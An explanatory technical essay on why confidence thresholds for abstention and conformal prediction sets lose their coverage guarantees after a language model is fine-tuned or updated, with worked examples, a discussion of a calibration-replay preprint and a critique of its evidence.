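# Why abstention thresholds stop working when a language model is updated or fine-tuned

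## How a confidence threshold is set, and why new weights cancel its guarantee

Selective prediction is a way to make a prediction system more reliable by letting it decline some questions. For each question, the system computes a confidence score, which is meant to be higher when its answer is more likely to be right. It answers if the score is above a cut-off, called the threshold. Otherwise it abstains, either by replying "I don't know" or by passing the question to a person or another model. The idea was already about sixty years old, by Geifman and El-Yaniv's estimate, when they applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

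A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. When the model lacks the relevant knowledge, it often produces a fluent but false answer, and the token probabilities give a rough warning of this. The confidence score can be the probability of the chosen letter on a multiple-choice question, or the average of the logprobs (the logarithms of the token probabilities) on a longer answer.

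A model may assign a probability of 0.90 to a whole class of answers and get only 70 percent of them right. To learn the error rate at a threshold of 0.90, an operator has to compare scores with outcomes on a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples that were not used in training. Statistical methods can then turn this comparison into a guarantee about future questions. These methods need no assumption about how the model works inside, but they do assume that the model stays the same. Developers break that assumption when they release new weights (the numbers a network learns in training), fine-tune the model by training it further on new material, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or rewrite the prompt around each question. The old threshold often stays in use after such a change. It is then a stale threshold, and the proof of its guarantee no longer applies.

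### Prediction sets and the rank argument

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that produce prediction sets. The system returns every candidate answer whose score passes a threshold, rather than a single answer. The set is meant to contain the correct answer at a stated rate, called the coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) describe the procedure in a few lines in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

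To set a threshold, a developer tests the model on questions with known answers, for example 200 multiple-choice questions. The uncertainty score for each question is one minus the probability that the model puts on the correct option, so a large score means that the model was badly wrong. With n calibration questions and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For n = 200 and α = 0.10, the product is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score. If that score is 0.90, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.10 on a new question.

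Under the theorem, the set contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − α. If the scores have no ties, that probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which in the example puts it between 90 and 90.5 percent.

The proof uses only the ranks of 201 scores, which are the 200 from calibration and the score of the correct option for the new question. If these scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks. (Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than independence.) The chance that the new score is no larger than the 181st smallest calibration score is therefore 181/201, or 90.05 percent. This is also the coverage, because the correct option enters the set exactly when its score is no larger than that threshold.

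The argument does not require a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that scores that were random noise would still give valid coverage. The sets would hold a random selection of options, large enough to include the right one nine times in ten. The ranks of the scores make the coverage valid, but the sets are useful only if the score is informative. This distinction matters again when someone repairs a threshold after an update.

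The 90 percent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. An operator has only one calibration set, and its actual coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 200 examples and 10 percent error this is Beta(181, 20), with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Roughly two operators in three would get coverage between 88 and 92 percent, and an unlucky one would get nearer 86. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which nearly always gives coverage between 88 and 92 percent. Chance variation in the calibration set could therefore explain coverage two points under target after a model update, but it is very unlikely to explain a shortfall of ten points.

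The coverage guarantee is also an average over questions. In one of their examples, nine people in ten belong to group A and the rest to group B. The sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, yet coverage is a valid 90 percent.

### Limiting errors among the answered questions

A system that must give one answer or none needs a bound on its selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers. Its participation is the share of questions it answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv and much of the literature on selective prediction call this share "coverage", but in conformal prediction that word has the meaning given above.

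The quantile rule does not control selective risk, the error rate among the answers that pass the threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers this error rate, but not always. If two of the model's five most confident answers are wrong, a threshold that keeps only those five does worse than a moderate one. Selective risk can be controlled by computing an ordinary confidence interval for the error rate of the answers that pass.

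Suppose k calibration answers pass the threshold and x of them are wrong. The observed rate x/k may flatter the system. The Clopper-Pearson bound, the exact upper limit for a yes-or-no outcome, is the error rate b at which seeing x or fewer errors in k answers would have probability δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to x) of C(k, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(k − j) = δ

Here C(k, j) counts the ways to pick j answers out of k, and δ is the risk the operator accepts of drawing an unlucky calibration set. The threshold passes if b is at most the risk limit α. This guarantee holds for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration draws, whereas conformal coverage holds on average over all of them.

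With no errors, the sum has a single term and the condition becomes (1 − α)^k ≤ δ. For a 10 percent risk limit and 95 percent confidence, that is 0.9^k ≤ 0.05. A system with a true error rate of 10 percent would get 28 answers in a row right about 5.2 percent of the time, which is slightly too often, and 29 in a row about 4.7 percent of the time. Certifying 10 percent risk at 95 percent confidence therefore takes at least 29 answers without an error. The minimum rises to 46 answers with one error and 61 with two. These counts exclude abstentions, so at 20 percent participation an operator needs about 145 labelled questions to collect 29 answers.

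*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives the formula for this minimum, k ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)), and compares it with the minimum from Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser bound. At the same 10 percent error limit and 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 150 error-free answers.

The figure of 29 also assumes that the operator fixed the threshold before looking at the data. In practice, people search for the loosest threshold that passes, and each extra candidate is another chance to pass by luck. A simple remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep that number small with a binary search, which tests only eight thresholds for 200 calibration examples. At δ = 0.05, this raises the minimum number of accepted answers, when all of them are correct, from 29 to 49. Testing all 200 scores as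 candidates raises it to 79. For 200 candidates at 90 percent confidence, Zhou and Wang get a minimum of 73 with Clopper-Pearson and 380 with Hoeffding, which is more than the calibration set contains. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid dividing δ by starting from the strictest threshold, loosening it step by step, and stopping the first time the bound exceeds the limit. The scan has to start at a threshold that at least 29 answers pass, because a smaller set fails the test even when every answer in it is right.

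Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the bound on image classifiers with a very cautious δ of 0.001. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they calibrated on about 5,000 images with a risk limit of 1 percent. On about 5,000 held-out images, the classifier answered 78.6 percent and got 0.92 percent of those wrong.

Zhou and Wang tested skipping the bound and picking the loosest threshold whose observed error on the calibration data is within the limit. In synthetic trials with 200 calibration points and a 5 percent limit, the true error rate exceeded the limit 49 to 73 percent of the time. The certified rules never exceeded the limit in 2,700 synthetic runs, but they abstain more, especially when the score separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random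 wrong one, with 0.5 as chance. On real recordings of faulty machines, where half the clips were anomalous and the detectors' AUROC was about 0.65 at best, the scores were so weak that every certified rule abstained almost everywhere for limits up to 20 percent.

### Abstention for free-form answers

Prediction sets suit multiple-choice questions. A free-form question has no finite list of candidate answers, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so nobody can compute the probability of a correct answer in one step. In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and co-authors addressed this with conformal abstention, which calibrates the decision to answer instead of producing a prediction set.

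They use conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that bounds the average of a loss. Here the loss is 1 when the model answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise, so it never rises as the system abstains more, as the method requires. They choose the most permissive threshold at which the average calibration loss is at most α − (1 − α)/n. With 200 calibration examples and α = 0.10, the limit is 0.0955, so the system may answer wrongly on at most 19 of the 200. To decide whether two differently worded answers match, they use a similarity function with a cut-off, which they also calibrate.

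In a successor paper, *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to the quantity the 2024 method bounds, which is the joint probability that the model answers and is wrong. A system that answers one question in five and gets half of those wrong has a joint error of 10 percent, but users see an error rate of 50 percent among the answers they receive. Xu and colleagues argue that, since anyone can observe whether the system answered, the useful quantity is the probability that an answer is correct given that the system gave one, which equals one minus the selective risk.

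They get there in two steps. For each calibration question the model writes an answer, and the method computes an uncertainty score from it, for instance its perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average logprob. The quantile rule, applied to these scores, gives a threshold at which the system answers at least a chosen share of questions. This is the participation guarantee, and it uses no labels. The second step looks at the graded answers. If c of the n calibration answers are correct, and a share of at least 1 − β of correct answers falls under the threshold, Bayes' rule gives a lower bound on correctness among the answered questions:

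(1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

where 1 − α is now the chosen participation. Take 200 questions, 120 of them answered correctly, and a participation of one half. If 90 of the 120 correct answers fall under the threshold, 1 − β is 90/121, or 0.744, and the bound is 0.744 / 0.505 × 0.6, about 88 percent. The model on its own is right 60 percent of the time.

Xu and colleagues set the last factor, the chance of a correct answer, equal to c/n, the accuracy in the calibration sample. The two are equal only on average over samples. For a model with 60 percent accuracy, c/n from 200 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The Clopper-Pearson bound accounts for this sampling error and the formula does not, so the bound is safer when the calibration set is small.

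Xu and colleagues also contribute a better score. It uses the model's internal activations to measure how far, and in which direction, the parts of the network that store factual knowledge move the representation of the question. On six question sets with Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the score's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity. Average correctness among answered questions was 75 percent. But the score depends on the averages and covariances of one network's activations, and on a small calibrating model trained on top of them. New weights would make all of these out of date, along with the threshold.

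### What new weights do to a fixed threshold

Both guarantees rest on exchangeability. Xu and colleagues prove, as a lemma, that if the questions with their reference answers are exchangeable, then so are the pairs of uncertainty score and correctness. This holds because one fixed model processes all n + 1 questions, and applying the same function to every item in an exchangeable list keeps the list exchangeable. After an update, the 200 calibration scores come from the old model and the new score comes from the new one, so exchangeability can fail however alike the questions are. The new score is then no longer guaranteed an equal chance at each of the 201 ranks.

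What goes is the proof. The error rate itself may rise, fall or stay where it was.

It can rise even if the model's preferred answer to every question stays the same. A model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each option, then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. With two options, the odds in favour of the preferred one are e raised to the gap between the two logits. If an update doubles every logit, the gap doubles and the odds are squared. Suppose the old model gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. The new odds are 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.90, the old system abstained on this question, but the new one gives the wrong answer.

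The prediction set fails on the same question too. The true option had a probability of 0.20, so a set that keeps options above 0.10 included it. After the doubling, its probability is 1/17, about 0.06, so the set excludes it.

Such a change leaves the options in the same order. Xu and colleagues prove this for a rescaling of the internal vector from which a model computes its logits. The table shows how the change affects a range of confidences and, for comparison, how the opposite change, halving the logits, affects them.

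| Confidence before the update | Logits doubled | Logits halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.91 |

The second row shows that, after doubling, a threshold of 0.90 selects the questions that a threshold of 0.75 selected before. Suppose the old model gave 400 questions a confidence of 0.95, with 5 percent of them wrong, and 300 questions a confidence of 0.80, with 20 percent wrong. The old system answered the 400 and made 20 errors, a selective risk of 5 percent. The updated system answers all 700 and makes 80 errors, a risk of 11.4 percent, which exceeds the 10 percent limit that the old system met. Halving has the opposite effect. Only questions that the old model scored at about 0.988 or higher still pass, so errors become rarer but the system declines nearly everything.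 An operator who watches only the error rate would mistake this for an improvement.

In this example, the problem is easy to repair completely. Moving the threshold from 0.90 to 0.988 selects exactly the old questions, and moving the set cut-off from 0.10 to about 0.012 restores the old sets. The doubling changes neither accuracy nor AUROC, because it shifts every confidence but keeps them in the same order. A developer who compared the two versions only on accuracy and AUROC would find no difference.

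Actual fine-tuning raises confidence on some questions more than on others and changes some of the answers, so the ranking of answers by confidence can get worse. Recalibration can then bring the errors back under the limit only by having the model answer fewer questions. The coverage that a fixed threshold loses in practice has to be measured, and it varies a good deal with the kind of training.

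Zhou and Wang tested whether the certificate holds when calibration and test data are not exchangeable. They made six synthetic groups of examples with different error rates and score distributions. When calibration and test data both mixed all six groups, the Clopper-Pearson rule with a 10 percent limit exceeded that limit in none of 100 trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the same rule exceeded its limit in 27 of 100 trials, where δ allowed 10, because the data were no longer exchangeable. Averaging hid how severe the failures could be, as a further experiment with detectors of AI-generated images showed. With a 20 percent limit, the rule never exceeded it when the test data contained at most one of the three hardest image generators, and always exceeded it when they contained all three.

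This evidence comes from synthetic data and image detectors, and the examples changed while the detector stayed fixed. In a language-model update, the model changes instead. In both cases the new scores come from a different distribution than the calibration scores, so the mechanism carries over, but the percentages do not.

The standard corrections for shifting data don't address a change in the model itself. Weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, assumes that the score function stays the same. So does the bound that Angelopoulos and Bates give for slowly drifting data, in which the possible loss of coverage grows with the statistical distance between the calibration examples and the new one. If the model's weights change but the same users keep asking the same things, that distance is zero, so the formula predicts no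 loss of coverage even while true answers are dropping out of the prediction sets.

### Old thresholds, old scores and old questions

"Reusing the calibration data" can mean quite different things, and only some of them are safe.

An old threshold is a single number that summarises the old model's scores, so reusing it with a new model means assuming, without evidence, that little has changed.

The old scores are the 200 values the operator used to set the threshold, perhaps each marked right or wrong. Recomputing from them returns the same threshold, so it does not recalibrate for the new weights. Applying a tighter bound or a more cautious δ to the same scores still certifies only the old model.

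The old labelled questions can be reused because the questions and their reference answers do not depend on the model's weights. If they were a fair sample of what users asked before the update, they usually still are. Running them through the new model, which is called rescoring, gives 200 new scores from the same function that will score the next user's question, so exchangeability holds again. Choosing the threshold again from these scores is called recalibration.

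The old calibration questions can set a new threshold only if the mix of incoming questions has not changed and the reference answers are still true. Answers about current office-holders or prices, for example, may be out of date. The new model must also not have trained on the calibration questions. If they were in the fine-tuning data, the model will be more confident and accurate on them than on users' questions, and the new threshold will let through too many wrong answers. The original method requires calibration examples that the model never saw in training, so each update requires a new check for overlap.

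Rescoring multiple-choice questions takes little work. The new model reads each question once, the operator looks up the probability it gives the known correct option, and nobody has to label anything again. Free-form answers take more work because, in the setting of Xu and colleagues, the uncertainty score and the correctness mark in each calibration pair both depend on the answer the model wrote. Suppose the old model, asked for the capital of Australia, wrote "Sydney" and a grader marked it wrong. The old mark no longer applies if the new model writes "Canberra", and the old score is out of date if it writes "Sydney" with more confidence. The new model therefore has to write all 200 answers again, and a person or an automatic judge has to grade them against the references. Xu and colleagues use three automatic judges, two general language models and a specialised checker. Replacing one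 of them would change what counts as correct in the calibration file, even if the answering model stayed the same.

After an update, it is easier to restore a system's participation rate, the share of questions it answers, than its correctness. The threshold that makes a system answer half of its questions depends only on uncertainty scores, so an operator can reset it by running the new model on unlabelled questions, without grading the answers. The system will then answer half of the questions it receives, but the reset does not control its error rate.

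## Fine-tuning on one task after another

Retraining a large language model from scratch is expensive, so developers who want to add a skill or refresh its knowledge usually train the existing model further. Researchers call repeated updating continual learning, and *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveys its methods. Its best-known problem is forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task gets worse at earlier ones. Most studies therefore judge an update by how much accuracy remains on the earlier tasks. In a preprint of April 2026, Shihab, Akter and Sharma also measured coverage, which is how often a model's prediction sets contain the correct answer, and found that it fell by about 3.4 times as many percentage points as accuracy.

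### The experiments

Shihab, Akter and Sharma tested five open models from three families: Pythia with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, Llama 3 with 1 billion and 8 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They trained each model on eight sequences of tasks and ran each of the 40 combinations three times with different random seeds. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy the models lost on each sequence, averaged over all five.

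| Sequence | Tasks | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Six language tests, including sentiment, paraphrase, grammar and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) | 5.0 |
| SuperGLUE | Six harder tests of reading and inference | 5.0 |
| Legal | Reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD), then court rulings (CaseHOLD) | 6.2 |
| Medical | SQuAD, then medical questions (MedQA) | 4.2 |
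| Code | SQuAD, then programming problems | 8.0 |
| Difficulty | Exam questions from the MMLU benchmark in five bands of difficulty | 5.2 |
| Topic | News on politics, sports, technology, finance and health | 4.4 |
| Mixed | The legal, difficulty and topic sequences in alternation | 9.4 |

They updated the models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A network keeps most of its weights in large matrices, and in ordinary fine-tuning every entry of such a matrix W can change. With LoRA, the developer freezes W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their scaled product to W:

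W_new = W + (c/r) · BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and c is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Shihab and colleagues used rank 16 and c = 32, which doubles BA. They applied LoRA to four matrices in every attention layer, the part of the network that relates words to one another.

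The old threshold can stop working even though training changes so few numbers. BA has the same dimensions as W, and the model uses W + BA to process every question, so any answer's probability can change.

Each task had 10,000 training, 1,000 calibration and 2,000 test examples. Three passes through the training examples in batches of 32 make about 940 weight updates per task. Target coverage was 90 percent.

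Llama-3 8B lost about 3 points of accuracy on the GLUE sequence, while its coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61. Coverage on MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after one more round of training on an unrelated task. Chance variation in the calibration set cannot explain losses of this size. Coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points across all models and every sequence except code.

Shihab and colleagues then tested ten methods that developers use to reduce forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Learning without Forgetting trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs. Experience replay mixes some old training examples into the new data. The table gives results for Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence.

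| Training method | Accuracy loss (points) | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential fine-tuning | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| PackNet (reserves some weights for each task) | 3.5 | 30.2 |
| O-LoRA (keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles) | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| CODA-Prompt (learns short prompts instead of new weights) | 2.0 | 22.9 |
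| Experience replay, 1 percent of old data | 3.2 | 25.3 |
| Experience replay, 5 percent of old data | 1.7 | 22.8 |

The ten methods removed between 45 and 80 percent of the accuracy loss but only 9 to 31 percent of the coverage loss. Experience replay with 5 percent of the old data had the best results on both, but coverage still fell by almost 23 points.

### Why coverage falls further than accuracy

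A model's answer is right when the correct option has the highest probability, however low that probability is. But the prediction set includes the correct option only if its probability is above a fixed cut-off. An update can push many correct options below the cut-off without changing any answers, whether the model becomes more confident or less.

When an update makes a model more confident, for example by doubling every logit, correct options that the model did not rank first drop out of the prediction set. Accuracy does not change, because the model's answers to those questions were wrong before the update too.

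When a model is usually right, nearly all its correct answers have a high probability, so its cut-off is strict. A loss of confidence can then push correct answers below the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.70 and the old model gave the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.80. Halving the logits lowers that to 0.67. The correct answer is still the more likely one, but neither option passes the cut-off, so the prediction set is empty.

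Shihab and colleagues describe the failure as a model "becoming confidently wrong", which fits an update that raises confidence. Their GLUE result may also involve a loss of confidence. Every nonempty set contains the model's preferred answer, so coverage can fall below accuracy only if some sets are empty. Coverage was 0.61, so either Llama-3 8B answered at most 61 percent of the questions correctly or some of its sets were empty.

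To find out what drives the loss, they compared the distributions of scores before and after each update using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. This is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the share of scores below a threshold before the update and the share below it afterwards. The distance explained 89 percent of the variance in coverage loss, while the change in accuracy explained 18 percent.

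The 89 percent is unsurprising, because coverage loss on a task is the difference between these two shares at the old threshold. The distance is therefore an upper limit on coverage loss, and the two are bound to move together. The 18 percent is more informative, because nothing in the definitions makes accuracy a poor predictor of coverage loss. An operator who monitors only accuracy after each update could easily miss a large loss.

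A model's outputs can shift early in fine-tuning, well before it loses any knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 updates. After brief fine-tuning on half of the old questions, it answered the other half almost perfectly, so the early updates had changed how it answered but left most of its knowledge intact.

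Accuracy collapsed in that experiment, unlike in most of the runs by Shihab and colleagues. A new threshold could not have restored the correct answers, but a little more training did. Recalibration suits a model whose probabilities have shifted but which still ranks its answers about as well as before.

### Splitting the loss into model drift and data drift

After an update, the questions may have changed as well as the model. Shihab and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two causes. Write F(model, questions) for the share of correct answers whose uncertainty score is at or below the old threshold q. This is the coverage that the old threshold gives. The loss is

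F(old model, old questions) − F(new model, new questions)

Subtracting and adding F(new model, old questions) splits it into two differences:

[F(old model, old questions) − F(new model, old questions)] + [F(new model, old questions) − F(new model, new questions)]

In the first bracket, only the model changes. Suppose the update changes each score by at most η. A correct answer that scored below q − η before the update still scores below q, so only answers with old scores between q − η and q can drop out. If the density of the old scores is at most M, at most a share Mη of the answers can be lost. With M = 2 and η = 0.05, the model drift is at most 10 percentage points.

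To connect η to the weights, Shihab and colleagues assume that a score moves by at most L times the distance d between the old weights and the new ones. In the second bracket only the questions change, and the difference is at most their total variation distance TV, the largest gap between the probabilities that the old and new question distributions assign to any event. Together:

coverage loss ≤ M · L · d(old weights, new weights) + TV(old questions, new questions)

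If the kind of question stays the same after the update, TV is zero and the whole loss comes from the model. This happens when MNLI questions are given to a model that has since been trained on another task.

An operator can hardly use the bound to decide whether an old threshold is still safe, because L has to hold for every possible question. A single question whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 makes η at least 0.8, and with M = 2 the bound then allows a loss of more than 100 points. The data term is also uninformative when the tasks are unrelated. No text is both an MNLI question and a news article, so the total variation distance between those tasks is 1, its maximum.

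*Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage using training error instead of the distance between weights. It compares both versions of the model with an ideal model, the oracle, which does not need to be computed. If version A's coverage is within ε_A of the oracle's at every threshold, and version B's is within ε_B, then reusing A's threshold with B lowers coverage by at most ε_A + ε_B. If each ε is 3 points, coverage could fall from 90 to 84 percent. Each ε is on the order of the square root of the model's training error, so halving ε requires cutting the error to a quarter.

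This bound explains why replacing one well-trained version with another on the same task may do little harm. Sequential fine-tuning is harder because forgetting raises the new model's error on the old task, which loosens the bound. According to the same paper, recalibrating after the update restores the coverage guarantee, and any remaining training error then only makes the prediction sets larger.

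### Calibration replay

The repair that Shihab and colleagues propose is called calibration replay. It stores a small calibration set for each task and rescores it with the current model after every update:

1. Fine-tune the model on the new task as usual.
2. Take 200 labelled examples of that task, which must never enter training, and store them as the task's buffer.
3. Run the buffers of all tasks so far through the updated model and compute the uncertainty score of each correct answer.
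4. Sort the scores for each task separately and take the 181st smallest as that task's new threshold.
5. When a question arrives, identify its task and use that task's threshold.

The proof applies the rank argument for split conformal prediction to one task at a time. If the buffer is a fair sample of the task's questions, coverage on that task is at least 90 percent on average.

On the mixed sequence with Llama-3 8B, calibration replay cut the coverage loss from 33.1 points to 1.8. Shihab and colleagues compared it with cheaper repairs:

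| What sets the threshold | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| The old model's scores (stale threshold) | 33.1 |
| Current scores, from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 11.4 |
| Current scores, all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| Current scores, each task separately | 1.8 |

Recalibrating on only the latest task's data leaves out the tasks on which the model has drifted. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one fitted number, so it can undo a uniform doubling of the logits. If an update makes the model more confident on one task and less confident on another, one number cannot correct its confidence on both.

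Across all models and sequences except code, the repair reduced the average loss from 20.6 points to about 1.5. The order of the tasks also mattered much less. For Pythia-1.4B on five random orderings of GLUE, the standard deviation of the coverage loss fell from 4.1 points to 0.3.

The repair takes little computing. Over eight tasks, the model reads 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 7,200 buffer questions, compared with 240,000 readings of training examples. The memory saving is less clear. Shihab and colleagues say the buffers need less than 1 percent of the memory of ordinary experience replay, but they compare 1,600 stored examples with about 100,000 for replay of 1 percent of the training data, which is 1.6 percent. Their eight tasks also have only 80,000 training examples in total, so replay of 1 percent would store 800, half as many as calibration replay. The labels are probably a bigger drawback,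 because each task needs 200 examples that the developer could otherwise have used for training.

#### How many examples a task needs

Shihab and colleagues also bound the error that comes from a small buffer. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage on a task differs from the target by no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

for a buffer of m examples. With m = 200 and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69/400), or about 9.6 points, more than five times the 1.8 points they observed. The bound is loose because it holds at every possible threshold at once, including thresholds near the middle of the scores, where sampling noise is greatest. For planning, the exact Beta distribution that Angelopoulos and Bates give is more useful. With 200 examples, about 95 percent of calibration sets yield coverage within roughly four points of the target.

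The table compares the coverage losses Shihab and colleagues report for different buffer sizes with the standard deviation of coverage under the Beta distribution.

| Examples per task | Reported coverage loss (points) | Standard deviation under the Beta distribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The theorem guarantees average coverage of at least 90 percent at any buffer size, even 50. If coverage above 90 percent cancelled coverage below it, the average losses should be close to zero in every row. They are about as large as a typical random miss, so they probably count misses in both directions. If they do not, the calibration and test examples were not exchangeable, which violates the theorem's assumption.

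The losses also shrink roughly as m^(−0.7), faster than the m^(−0.5) expected from the spread of the Beta distribution. Shihab and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of the score distribution. But the Beta distribution depends only on ranks and is the same for any continuous distribution of scores, so smoothness cannot make its spread shrink faster. The faster rate may be chance, since there were only three seeds.

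### One threshold per task or one for all

A simpler method is to pool the buffers of all tasks and set one threshold, but its guarantee holds only for a question drawn at random from the whole mixture. With eight equally common tasks, coverage could be 98 percent on seven and 34 percent on the eighth and still average 90 percent.

Shihab and colleagues prove that a task's coverage can fall below the target by at most the total variation distance between that task and the mixture. For eight tasks with no questions in common, this distance is 1 − 1/8, so the bound allows a shortfall of 87.5 points. The shortfall can't actually exceed 70 points if the average error is 10 percent, because even if all the errors fall on one task, that task has 80 percent errors and 20 percent coverage. The measured shortfall was only 5.6 points, but this is an average, and the shortfall on a single task may have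 been much larger.

Setting a separate threshold for each group of questions is an established technique. Angelopoulos and Bates call it group-balanced conformal prediction and give the example of a medical classifier that should have the same coverage for every ethnic group. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, trace the general form, known as Mondrian conformal prediction, to a 2005 book by Vovk and co-authors. Calibration replay adds the step of rescoring every group after each model update.

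Earlier work has also replayed held-out examples for calibration. In *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024) tested five calibration methods on image sets and Atari games. Their "Replayed Calibration" method keeps validation examples from earlier tasks and fits the correction on these together with the current task's examples. They report large improvements in calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

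Li and colleagues keep the correction inside the model while it trains on the next task, so the correction can affect what the model learns. On a sequence of 100 image classes with ordinary experience replay, accuracy was 23 percent with temperature scaling and 15 percent with the replayed version, though both figures varied widely between runs. With a stronger training method, the replayed version was more accurate, at 42 percent compared with 33 percent. Calibration replay does not change the model's weights, so it cannot affect accuracy.

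Some earlier work had addressed the combination of changing models and coverage guarantees, which Shihab and colleagues call a blind spot in the literature. Gao and Liu (2025) had pointed out, in *Model Uncertainty Quantification by Conformal Prediction in Continual Learning*, that learning tasks in sequence violates exchangeability. The reference list of the preprint by Shihab and colleagues includes neither this paper nor the one by Li and colleagues.

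Per-task thresholds work only if the system knows which task each question belongs to. When it does not, one option is weighted conformal prediction, which *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts to language models.

An operator who knows which task a question belongs to can sometimes avoid the problem. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator can subtract one LoRA update from the frozen weights and add another with little overhead. They estimate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. An operator could therefore keep the MNLI update unchanged after setting its threshold and load it for every MNLI question. The old threshold would remain valid because it was set for that same model. However, later training would not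 improve the model's answers on MNLI. Calibration replay makes more sense when the developer wants one model to keep improving on all its tasks.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and all its results come from one group. Shihab and colleagues promise to release their code and data splits once a venue accepts the paper. No independent replication or published criticism seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

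Some of the models performed poorly on the tasks from the start. One baseline accuracy on MNLI is 0.30, below the 0.33 expected from random guessing among three labels. Accuracy that low can hardly fall further, so a small drop in accuracy alongside a large drop in coverage is weak evidence about how a competent model would behave. The low baseline may also inflate the average ratio of 3.4. If the scores are close to random noise, sets with 87 percent coverage must contain about 2.6 of the three labels on average, and sets with 34 percent coverage contain about one. The fall from 0.87 to 0.34 could mean that the sets shrank from nearly every label to a single guess. Recalibration would then restore coverage by putting nearly every label back, which would make the sets uninformative.

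Two tables report different accuracy losses for Llama-3 8B with calibration replay on the mixed sequence, one 8 points and the other 1.9. Plain fine-tuning loses 8.3 points, and calibration replay only moves thresholds, so 8 is the plausible figure. A loss of 1.9 would make calibration replay look better than nine of the ten rival methods on accuracy as well as on coverage. The 1.9 figure may come from a run that combined calibration replay with one of those methods.

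The result for PackNet is also hard to explain. The original PackNet freezes the weights that each task uses and, when that task's questions return, switches off the weights assigned to later tasks. The model should then produce exactly the same scores as before, so a threshold set for that task should lose no coverage. A loss of 30.2 points suggests that the implementation differed from the original or that the stale threshold came from a different task. If the threshold came from a different task, the change of questions would account for part of the 33.1 points, and the figure would overstate the harm done by the new weights.

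Shihab and colleagues also say each task had 10,000 training examples, which is more than some of the datasets contain. CommitmentBank, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, has only 250 training examples, and HumanEval, one of the two sources of programming problems, has 164 problems in all. The legal and medical sequences, which count towards the classification average, include SQuAD. Its answers are passages of text rather than choices from a list, so it is unclear what a prediction set contains for that task.

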